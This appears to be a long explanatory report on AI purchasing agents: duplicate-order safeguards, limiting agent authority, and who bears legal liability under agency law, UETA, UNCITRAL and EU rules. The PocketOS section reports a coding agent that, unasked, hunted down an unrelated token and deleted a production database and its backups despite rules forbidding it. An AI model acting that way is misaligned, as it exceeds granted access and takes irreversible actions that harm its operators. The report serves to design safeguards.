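Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a harness with a complete set of safeguards by causing crashes, lost replies and other faults at chosen points. The harness checked that each action was authorized, kept an action record, sent a key that the receiving system honored, reconciled after a crash, and saved evidence of what it had done. Xu compared it with three simpler versions that had no protection against repeats, and with versions that lacked particular safeguards.

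| Test | Full safeguards | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects after crashes or repeated requests | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Ambiguous outcomes after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Actions that took effect but that the harness never recorded as complete | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the action record and related functions |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the action record and related functions |

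The version without reconciliation created no duplicates, but it never confirmed whether its actions had taken effect. In the pump seal example, the company might have placed exactly one order without knowing it, and a colleague might then order another 40 seals by phone. Xu therefore treats preventing duplicates and recovering from a fault as separate problems.

The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one (3 instead of about 21 on the Windows machine). A company that places a few dozen orders a day would not notice the slowdown, but a busy payment service would. The safeguards can also block work. When Xu prevented the harness from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark an action as complete without evidence.

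Xu tested only one harness, with a simulated receiving system on the same machine. The requests came from 96 model responses, based on 24 cases, that Xu recorded in advance. Results were nearly identical on Windows and Linux, but both runs used the same responses, so the second adds little independent evidence. More importantly, no model wrote a new request during the trials, so every retry had the same content as the original. The result of 0 in 200 therefore doesn't show what would happen if the model changed the wording or the quantity. Li tested live models and found no duplicates in 432 retries with the original key, which suggests that keys also work with live models as long as the key stays the same.

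### When the supplier supports neither keys nor status queries

Some suppliers take orders through a web form or by email and offer no automatic way to check on them. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no procedure is then guaranteed to resolve a timed-out order correctly. Sending the order again risks a duplicate, assuming success risks a missing order, and cancelling risks trying to undo an order that was never placed. The agent can avoid all three risks by waiting, but it still won't know whether the order went through.

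Before the first order, the company should find out which suppliers are in this group. The labels in the Model Context Protocol won't be enough, because they can mark a tool as safe to repeat but cannot specify what key to send or how to ask about an earlier request. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers in July 2026 and found that 26% had no labels. A supplier's system may still accept keys, so the company has to read its documentation.

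When there is no automatic check, the best response to a timeout is usually to have a person call the supplier. Li's study included one service where agents could not check whether an action had taken effect. When a request there took effect without a normal confirmation, the stronger models turned to a human operator in 87% of cases. Agents created fewer duplicates on that service (13%) than on services without keys where they could check for themselves (28 to 31%), because those checks often missed requests that were still in progress.

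If nobody can reach the supplier before the deadline, the manager has to choose which mistake to risk. Let $q$ be the chance that the first order went through, $D$ the cost of a duplicate and $M$ the cost of a missing order. Ordering again has the lower expected cost if

$$qD < (1-q)M$$

With the 60% from the earlier example, the manager should order again only if a missing order would cost more than 1.5 times as much as a duplicate. If returning 40 extra seals costs $500 and a stopped pump costs $10,000, a second order makes sense. If the company has enough seals for another month, it can wait for the delivery or the invoice. The second order should carry the same purchase order number as the first and a note that it may be a duplicate, so that a clerk who sees both can call before shipping 80 seals.

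## Setting an agent's authority and judging whether its act binds the principal

An idempotency key keeps the supplier from carrying out the same order twice, but it doesn't catch errors in the order. Suppose the pump-seal agent writes 400 instead of 40 and sends the supplier an order worth $48,400 before freight. The company has to work out why nothing stopped the order, and the supplier has to decide whether it can ship the seals and expect payment. Both answers depend on how firmly the company has limited the agent's authority and how much the supplier knows about those limits.

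### The PocketOS deletion

The manager's "no more than $5,000" is part of the prompt. It makes an expensive order less likely, but the model may still produce one in some runs. A credential, such as a password or an access token, can set a firmer limit, but only if it grants narrow permissions. The system that receives the credential checks what its holder may do, regardless of what the model generated.

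On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token that would give it access and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway, the company that hosted the database, also accepted it for deleting production data. A single call deleted the database and the backups on the same volume.

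The agent's standing rules prohibited it from guessing and from running certain irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken, and headline writers called this a confession. A model can write such a list without access to what caused its earlier output, so the list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. It does suggest that the rules were in the prompt and didn't prevent the deletion.

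Crane wrote that every Railway token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to choose when creating one. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the narrower tokens mostly limit where the holder can act, while Crane also wanted limits on what the holder can do there. A token for the test environment would have prevented this deletion, but a production token for changing domains might still have allowed it.

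Railway recovered the data after Crane had already gone back to a three-month-old backup. It also changed the interface the agent had used so that deletions take 48 hours to become final, as they already did on the website (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

### Turning the instruction into limits

For the pump seals, the company can convert each part of the manager's instruction into a limit that some other system enforces.

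| Instruction | Limit outside the model | Mistake that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| "40 pump seals" | The harness rejects any other quantity | 40 seals of the wrong type |
| "From an approved supplier" | The agent has logins only for approved suppliers | The more expensive of two approved suppliers |
| "No more than $5,000" | The payment card declines a higher total | Several orders that each cost less than $5,000 |
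| "By Friday" | The login stops working on Friday afternoon | An order that arrives too late |

A spending cap is a poor check on quantity. It would stop an order for 400 seals at $121 each, but at $12 each the same order would total $4,800 and go through. The cap should also apply to the combined total of all orders for the same request. Otherwise, an agent that loses track of its earlier purchases could place ten orders for 40 seals, each totaling $4,950 and within the cap.

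The agent's login should let it place orders but not raise the company's credit limit, change the delivery address or edit the list of approved suppliers. The company should also keep every other credential off the machine where the agent works, since the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. The agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" could only do so because it had administrator rights, which its task didn't require.

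Acts that the company can't undo need a person's approval. Crane argues that the agent must not be able to complete the approval itself, which rules out a web page confirmation box that the agent can click. The manager could instead receive a phone message showing the supplier, part, quantity and total. The harness should then send the order only if every field matches the approved version, so that the agent can't get approval for 40 seals and order 400.

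If the manager has to approve fifty requests a day, he or she will approve some without checking them. The company can reduce the number of requests by making more acts reversible, as Railway did. For example, the harness could ask for approval only for orders above a certain amount and hold smaller orders for an hour so that the manager can cancel them at no cost.

### What the supplier can see

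Suppose the company set none of these limits and the supplier has received the order for 400 seals. The supplier has some evidence about the order, but no single piece is conclusive.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid login | The order came through the company's account | Whether anyone at the company wanted 400 seals |
| Past orders | The company usually buys 40 | Whether it needs more this time |
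| The company's statements, such as "our agent may order up to $5,000" | The agent's authority has a limit | Whether the company has since changed the limit |
| A signed mandate | The company permitted orders on certain terms | Whether this order is a sensible one |

The supplier can't see the manager's instruction and doesn't know which model version wrote the order, how often the agent makes mistakes, or whether a person checked the order. It may not even be able to tell from the login that software placed the order.

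Past orders are evidence of both how many seals the company's pumps use and how reliably its agent orders them. Suppose the agent has placed 24 orders with this supplier, all for 40 seals and all apparently correct. An update to the agent doesn't affect the evidence about the pumps, but it can make the evidence about reliability obsolete. If the agent has stayed the same, 24 correct orders are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 12%. If the provider replaced the model after the 20th order, only four orders describe the current agent, and they are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%. The supplier can't tell which figure applies, because even the company may not have noticed the update.

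The supplier can still conclude that an order for 400 is suspicious. Suppose that among 1,000 orders, the company really wants 400 seals twice and the agent adds a zero by mistake five times. Five out of seven orders for 400 are then mistakes, even though the agent gets the quantity right 99.5% of the time. If an update reduced these mistakes to one in 1,000 orders, a third of the orders for 400 would still be wrong. A phone call before shipping costs very little compared with $48,400.

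### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

If a human buyer had ordered the 400 seals, agency law, which governs one person acting for another, would determine whether the company had to pay. The buyer has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, including unstated things that the job plainly requires. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a whiskey bar manager who is in charge of the menu and buys mocktail supplies in January. She has actual authority to buy them, even though nobody told her to, because choosing them is part of her job.

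An instruction to buy 40 seals gives no actual authority to buy 400. It is harder to decide whether a $5,000 limit allows an order quoted at $4,840 plus $190 for freight. With a human buyer, a court would ask how a reasonable person in that job would have understood the limit. It could ask the same about an agent's order, but it would have to imagine a reasonable person in the software's place.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has permission. Stanford Law School's example, in which the bar manager tells a distributor that she is authorized to make agreements, omits the requirement that the belief come from the principal. The bar could meet that requirement by giving her the title of manager or paying for her earlier purchases. If a language model agent writes "I am authorized to order 400 seals",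 that statement does not give the supplier a right to rely on it.

The company's own conduct counts, because paying for 24 orders has given the supplier good reason to believe that the company will honor the agent's orders for about 40 seals. A software update doesn't weaken that belief, which is about what the company will pay for, not how the software works. The 24 orders also make it less reasonable to believe that the agent is authorized to order 400.

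A private limit on the agent's authority doesn't protect the company from a supplier that has no reason to suspect the limit exists, so the company should tell its suppliers what the agent may order. If the agent fails its regression tests and loses permission to buy, the company should notify them, as it would if a human buyer had left.

Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the company can ratify the order by approving it afterwards, which makes it binding as if the agent had been allowed to place it. The company can also ratify by its conduct, for example by fitting the extra seals to its pumps after learning of the mistake. A warehouse worker who stacks the boxes without counting the seals probably hasn't ratified the order, because ratification requires knowledge of the important facts. The company has to accept the whole order or none of it, so it can't keep 40 seals at the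 bulk price and reject the rest. It should compare the delivery with the manager's request before it pays, because a payment may look like approval.

### Whether software can be an agent in the legal sense

These rules were developed for people. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who led the work on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law. DeMott views agentic AI as a tool that one party develops and another uses, not as the legal agent of either. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for another and owes that person loyalty. An agent can also be liable for losses, which is useful only if the agent has money of its own. Software meets none of these conditions, however independently it operates.

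DeMott nevertheless thinks apparent authority could be a basis for liability when a company presents a tool to outsiders as acting for it. Mik objects that if the software is a tool, its user is responsible anyway, so apparent authority adds nothing. Apparent authority also requires the outsider to see a principal and a separate agent, and Mik doubts that people do. Someone who buys from an Amazon shopping bot probably thinks of the bot and the company as one. A belief in a separate agent is even harder to find when the software works out of sight or deals with another agent.

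The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports Mik on this point. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively. The page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule, but the tribunal held that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's site against another. It also rejected the argument that Air Canada wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

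*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision about a careless false statement, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether software had made a contract. Under its reasoning, the company could not blame the agent for the 400 seals as if the agent were a separate party. But the company wouldn't necessarily have to pay, because Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. That is easier for a passenger who reads a plausible refund policy than for a supplier who receives an order ten times the usual size.

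The best argument for using agency law is that it can limit the company's responsibility as well as establish it. If the agent is only a tool, the order for 400 counts as the company's own, and the company needs a legal ground, such as mistake, to escape it. Under apparent authority, the supplier first has to show that it reasonably believed the agent could order that many. Mik's doubt about whether there are two entities is also weaker here than at Amazon, because a company that writes "our purchasing agent may order up to $5,000" has told the supplier that there is a separate buyer with limited powers.

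*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that if companies could disown what their chatbots promise, they would save money on staff while their customers bore the losses from errors. It argues that apparent authority already prevents this without making AI a legal person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that agency law is also useful for designing agents. Computer scientists have long worked on software that must act on incomplete instructions, a problem that resembles implied authority, but they have given less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with.

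The analogy has limits even for people who find it useful. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems such as hidden information and excessive discretion, but warns that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement companies use to control human agents may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas many parties shape an AI agent's behavior, including the company that trained the model and the one that built the application. A court could therefore get several answers about who controlled the purchasing agent.

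### Automated orders under US law

American law on electronic contracts avoids the question of legal agency by treating a program as a tool of the person who uses it. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents". Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, they can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, so the company can't escape the order for 400 seals just because nobody saw it.

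The order also counts as the company's act. The Act's drafters gave the example of a computer that automatically orders goods when stock runs low, and attributed its orders to the person who had programmed it. They foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

The Act has separate rules for errors. In the drafters' example, which resembles the pump seals case, a buyer orders 100 items and the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. The outcome depends first on whether the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the company's accounts system confirms every quantity in a separate message, and the supplier has agreed to compare that message with the order. If the supplier receives a confirmation for 40 and ships 400 without checking it, the company can reject the order because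 the company followed the procedure and the supplier didn't.

Without such an agreement, the general law of mistake applies. An American buyer can often cancel a contract over a serious mistake if the seller had reason to know about it, so the 24 earlier orders for 40 seals would help the company. A new supplier might reasonably take 400 for an ordinary quantity, and the company would then probably have to pay or negotiate. The Act also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system and gets no chance to correct it. This protection doesn't cover the order for 400 seals, because the company's own software made the mistake.

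### The UN rule on unexpected actions

The newer Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals directly with software that behaves unpredictably, covering both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the text in July 2024 and published it in 2025 with a guide for legislators. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

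Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, it counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if that person didn't know about the individual operations. The guide lists several relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the 400 seals, all three point to the company. The company can't disown the order merely by showing that it was unexpected.

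That the order belongs to the company doesn't settle whether the supplier can enforce it. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the supplier from relying on the order if two conditions hold:

1. The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

The first condition is a problem for anyone who uses a language model. Such agents are known to make mistakes, and the company's own tests may have produced an order with an extra zero, so the supplier could argue that the company should have expected one. But if general awareness of errors were enough to defeat the company's case, Article 8 would hardly ever help users of AI, even though AI systems are its main focus according to the guide. It makes more sense to ask whether the company could have expected this particular order, given the type of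 purchase and the parties' past dealings, which are among the factors in the guide. A company that had repeatedly seen its agent add zeros to orders would still have a weak case.

The second condition depends on what the supplier had reason to know. A supplier with 24 orders for 40 seals on file should at least suspect a mistake when it receives one for 400. A supplier that has never dealt with the company has no such warning, so the same error could bind the company to the new supplier but not to the first. The kind of mistake also matters. An order for 44 seals would look normal to both suppliers, so the company would almost certainly have to accept it.

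Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so the company and supplier can write a clearer rule themselves. They could agree, for example, that an order for more than 100 seals binds neither side until a named employee confirms it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms that the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May 2026. UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information such as operation logs, but left this to other laws. A supplier that wants to know when the agent changes will therefore usually need a contract that requires the company to report it.

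### Mistakes that nobody programmed

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply the law of mistake to trades between two programs. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left very few orders on it. The exchange's software then made two customers buy ether at the best available price, about 10 bitcoins per ether, or 250 times the market rate. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold them about 309 ether for roughly 3,093 bitcoins in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

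Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore's common law, this defence requires that the other side actually knew of a mistake about a term of the contract. A more flexible rule, based on fairness, can apply if the other side only should have known and also behaved unconscionably. The majority found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term. It also considered the case in which their mistake did qualify, which raised the question of what B2C2 had known, since no person there had seen the trades before they happened.

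B2C2's program was deterministic, so the court reasoned that its output reflected the programmer's decisions. It therefore asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and had set out to profit from that mistake. It considered what the programmer and anyone running the program knew up to the moment of the trade. The programmer had set the price of 10 bitcoins mainly to keep the software working when the exchange was nearly empty, and to protect B2C2 if a trade did occur. The majority rejected the defence for this reason, and Quoine lost the contract claim.

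The court said that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer told it to do, and it treated these two descriptions as equivalent. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, which examines the Singapore rules for systems that run without human involvement, pairs the same two properties. A trading formula has both, but a language model can have the first without the second. At temperature 0 on a batch-invariant server, a model could write "400" every time it received the same prompt, although nobody had ever chosen that number. Making the agent deterministic would therefore not make the court's test work.

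Other parts of the judgment don't depend on determinism. The contracts were valid although nobody knew their terms in advance, because both sides had chosen to trade through software and accepted its results, at least within its programmed parameters. A purchasing agent has few such parameters unless the company sets firm limits. If the company set a $5,000 cap and told the supplier about it, the company can argue that it never agreed to be bound by an order for $48,400. The company also has a stronger position than Quoine's customers because the quantity of seals is a term of the contract.

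A judge can easily answer the court's question about knowledge if a clerk at the supplier accepted the order, by asking what the clerk knew. If a program with fixed rules accepted it, the judge can ask what its programmer intended. But if the supplier also uses a language model agent, there may be no person whose knowledge fits the test. A court could still consider what the people running the sales agent had learned. If they had seen it accept several obvious mistakes and left it running to keep the profit, that would count against the supplier under the court's reasoning.

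The sales agent's log might also contain the sentence "400 is probably a typing error". Under agency law, a principal is generally treated as knowing what its agent knows about the job. Mik is wary of applying this rule to AI because it was made for knowledge in human brains, and knowledge in a model's weights is hard to extract. That objection is weaker for a sentence in a log, which people can read directly. A court could also avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable supplier would have known, as Article 8 does.

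### What a signed mandate proves

Some payment protocols for agents give the supplier better evidence of an agent's authority than a login does. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in 2025, uses signed, machine-readable statements called mandates to record what an agent may do for its principal. A user who is present can sign a mandate for a specific basket of goods. A user who will be absent can sign one that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy later if they are met.

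For the pump seals, a mandate would work like this:

1. The company writes down the terms: 40 seals, approved suppliers only, at most $5,000 including freight, valid until Friday.
2. It signs them with a private key, a secret number that the agent can't read.
3. The agent sends the mandate to the supplier with its order.
4. The supplier checks the signature with the company's public key, which reveals any change to the terms, and compares the order with them.

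If the agent orders 400 seals under this mandate, the supplier's software can reject the order at once. A supplier that ships them anyway can hardly claim it believed the agent had permission. If the agent instead orders 40 seals at $4,950, the supplier has strong evidence that the company allowed the order, even if the provider updated the model that morning.

The signature proves only that someone with the key approved the terms. If the agent drafts the mandate itself and writes "400", a manager who signs without reading it gives the supplier proof of permission for the wrong quantity. A vague mandate can cause the same problem. A mandate for "pump parts, up to $50,000 per quarter" would cover the 400 seals, and the supplier would have less reason to call.

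A valid mandate can also be used twice. If the agent shows it to two suppliers, each can verify the signature and ship 40 seals without knowing about the other. To prevent this, either the suppliers must check a shared record of used mandates or the company must name a single supplier in the mandate. The company also needs a way to revoke a mandate before it expires, and suppliers must check for a revocation before they ship.

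An agent can choose badly even under a narrow mandate that it uses only once. It may buy seals from one approved supplier for $4,950 when another offers them for $4,200. If the mandate specifies only "pump seals", the agent may order seals that fit a different pump. Both orders pass every check in the protocol. A supplier that had no reason to suspect a mistake can insist on payment, so the company will have to bear the loss or recover it from someone else, such as the provider.

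## Deciding who bears the loss when an agent acts wrongly

Suppose a new supplier had no reason to question the order for 400 seals, so the company has to pay $48,400. The supplier takes back the 360 extra seals for a 20% fee, so the company loses $8,712. Whether someone else should pay part of that depends on why the agent ordered 400.

### Four causes of the same wrong order

If an agent is meant to order 40 seals and 400 arrive, the error could have several causes. The model may have written an extra zero by chance in that run. The provider may have changed the agent that morning without announcing it. The supplier may not have stated in its catalogue that the seals come in packs of ten, so the agent ordered 40 packs. Or the manager may have asked for "enough seals for the shutdown" and left the agent to guess the number.

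There are three common tests for who should pay. The first is who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, because making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution. The second is who could have known about the danger, since it seems unfair to charge people for risks they couldn't see. The third is who can best absorb the loss, because a sum that would ruin a small company may hardly matter to an insurer with thousands of customers.

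| Cause | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Who could have known | Who can absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky run | The company, by having its harness check the quantity | Both the company and the provider knew that it happens, but not when | The provider or an insurer |
| Undisclosed update | The provider, by testing and announcing it | The provider | The provider, unless many customers' agents fail at once |
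| Failed tool (the catalogue) | The supplier | The supplier | The larger of the two businesses |
| Vague instruction | The manager, by giving a number | The manager | The company, if the loss is small |

The tests give different answers for the unlucky run. The company could have added a quantity check in an afternoon, while the provider would have had to make the model better at copying numbers. But the provider could absorb the loss more easily by adding a little to every customer's bill. If it did, the company would have less reason to build the check, and customers who prevented such mistakes would pay for those who didn't. The company should therefore bear this loss, because its check would prevent the mistake, while a refund would only shift the loss to the provider and its other customers.

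They also differ on the undisclosed update. The provider could most easily have known about and prevented it, but may face claims from thousands of customers in the same week. The case of the vague instruction is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the agent could have asked the manager for a number, and the provider's training affects how often it asks.

All this assumes that someone can find the cause. An extra zero looks the same whether it came from chance or an update, and finding out which takes saved requests and perhaps dozens of test runs. That may be worthwhile for a loss of $8,712 but not for one of $300, so it makes sense to investigate only large losses and let whoever suffered a small one bear it.

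### Estimating the expected loss

To decide how much protection it needs, the company can multiply the number of errors it expects by what each one costs. Suppose its agent places 10,000 orders of all kinds a year:

| Kind of error | Share of orders | Errors per year | Cost of each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as a wrong part | 0.5% | 50 | $300 | $15,000 |
| Disastrous, such as a large payment to a fraudster | 0.01% | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

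The expected loss totals $65,000, or $6.50 per order. One error in 51 is disastrous, and it accounts for 77% of that loss.

The average error rate does not reflect this. If a new model halves the rate of ordinary errors to 0.25% but doubles the rate of disastrous ones to 0.02%, the overall error rate falls from 0.51% to 0.27%. The new model looks almost twice as good, but the expected loss rises to $107,500.

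Test runs would probably not reveal disastrous errors. In 300 test orders, the company has a 78% chance of seeing at least one ordinary error but only a 3% chance of seeing a disastrous one. It would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that disasters happen no more than once in 10,000 orders. At 10,000 orders a year, those runs would take three years, and the provider might well retire the model before then.

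Past losses are also a poor guide to expected losses. If disasters occur independently, the company will have none in 37% of years and two or more in 26%. After a year with only $15,000 of losses, the manager may conclude that the agent is cheap to run, although the expected loss was $65,000.

The company can do more to reduce the size of a disaster than its frequency. If a payment limit lowers the maximum cost of an order from $50,000 to $5,000, the expected loss drops to $20,000 a year without any change to the agent. The limit works only for losses that pass through the payment system, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database.

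### When every customer's agent fails at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each expect an average of one $50,000 loss a year, for a total of $50 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will be within about $3.1 million of that in 19 years out of 20, so an insurer can charge each company a little over $50,000 and be fairly sure of covering the claims.

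Now suppose that all the disasters come from faulty updates. One such update arrives every ten years on average, and each company's agent places ten disastrous orders before anyone stops it. The average loss per company is still $50,000 a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in the year of a faulty update, and signing up more customers only increases that payout.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If each company's yearly loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two companies' losses have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average loss across $n$ companies is

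$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each company's loss has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of \$50,000 and losses are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average loss per company is about \$1,600 in a pool of 1,000 companies and \$500 in a pool of 10,000. If the correlation between companies' losses is 0.1, the figures are about \$15,900 and \$15,800, so adding 9,000 companies barely reduces the uncertainty.

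Such a correlation can arise through a shared software kit, which is how Anthropic's faulty changes in the spring of 2026 reached other companies' agents. It is rarely complete, though. Those changes affected different users at different times, and a company whose own software checked every order would have lost less than one that relied on the model. Providers can reduce the correlation further by releasing updates gradually, so that a fault appears in a few customers' agents before it reaches the rest.

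### Negligence when the tool varies

If the company and the provider have no agreement about a loss, the company may try to show that the provider was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a person can review an order for $10. Reviewing all 10,000 orders would cost $100,000, which is more than the $65,000 that perfect reviews could save. But if only 200 orders a year exceed $5,000, reviewing those costs $2,000 and could prevent most of the $50,000 loss from disasters. A company that skipped this review would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care.

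Anyone who uses an agent can be expected to know that it varies from run to run, so a record of a hundred correct orders is a weak defence. A court would more likely ask whether the company had tested the agent, limited its powers and checked its costly acts. It could also ask whether the provider had tested its update and warned customers. A company that never tested its agent would look worse than one whose tests had revealed a weakness, though some companies may fear that their own results will prove they knew about it.

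The standard of care will probably rise. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which warns that today's reasonable care may look like negligence once industry standards are established. Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the AI for the harm, but it doesn't settle which defendant should pay.

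The company often can't recover the cost of the surplus seals by suing for negligence. When two businesses have a contract, many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses and leave those losses to the contract. The company would have a stronger claim if the agent's mistake had damaged a pump or injured someone.

### Undoing a mistaken order under US law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's automated system. West Virginia's version, set out in *Effect of change or error*, applies only if the system gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the individual reports it promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the goods, and has not benefited from them. The parties cannot remove this right by contract.

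The statute covers only an error "made by the individual", so a person who types 400 instead of 40 into a supplier's ordering bot may be able to undo the order. The Act's drafters explained that errors by the software itself fall under other rules, such as the law of mistake. Some commentators describe the statute as broader than it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says it covers purchases that an AI shopping agent makes for its user, even if the user didn't cause the error. Stanford Law School similarly describes a right to reverse a transaction if the agent provided no way to correct a mistake.

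A supplier can protect itself by showing the quantity and total and asking the buyer to confirm them. This works well when a person is buying, but an agent may confirm its own mistake, and the supplier can then argue that the buyer had a chance to correct the order.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected that date from December 9.

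The directive will rarely help a business that has lost money. It covers only damage suffered by natural persons, which means death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. The company could not claim for its surplus seals. But if the agent orders the wrong seal and a pump sprays a worker with hot fluid, the worker could claim against the agent's manufacturer. The company might itself be that manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

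The worker would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It isn't clear whether one bad run in 10,000 would prove a defect, since people know that agents make mistakes.

The rules on updates are stricter. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider has this control as long as it can send updates. If its agent was safe at launch in January and a March update made it dangerous, the provider can't avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe at launch.

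The directive also makes it easier to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. If the worker makes a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that a defect is likely. The provider may rebut these presumptions. No contract can take away the worker's right to compensation.

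### The FTC chairman on agents and responsibility

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. On September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued for trying existing law before adding new law, and objected to language that treats agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do and said that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson meant that companies had claimed their systems escaped human control when the records showed the systems following instructions.

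The comparison fits an unlucky run less well, because when a manager asks for 40 seals and gets 400, the tool hasn't done what the manager asked. Brinsa more usefully distinguishes between the developer, who sets the agent's default behaviour, the deployer, who supplies its logins and limits, and the user, who makes the request. In the pump seal example, the company is both deployer and user, so under this division it would have to explain why the agent was able to order 400 seals.

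Brinsa stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law. Ferguson had also taken a narrower position in his 2024 dissent from the FTC's action against Rytr, an AI writing service whose users could generate fake reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable merely because others could misuse its product. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency should not oversee AI in general.

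The FTC has since started an inquiry into AI developers. An official said on September 30 that the agency would demand information and testimony from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The inquiry concerns risks to consumers, so it is unlikely to get a business its money back, but it may affect what records companies keep. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need tamper-proof logs of who authorized each task, with what permissions and within what limits.

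### What provider contracts cover

Because these rules leave most business losses to the contract, the provider's terms matter more than any of them.

| Terms | What the customer answers for | The most the customer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | All activity under its account, and checking whether outputs suit its purpose | The fees it paid in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, consumer | All actions the service takes for the user | The fees from the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater |
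| OpenAI, business | Everything its affiliates do under its account | What it paid in the past 12 months, with exceptions |

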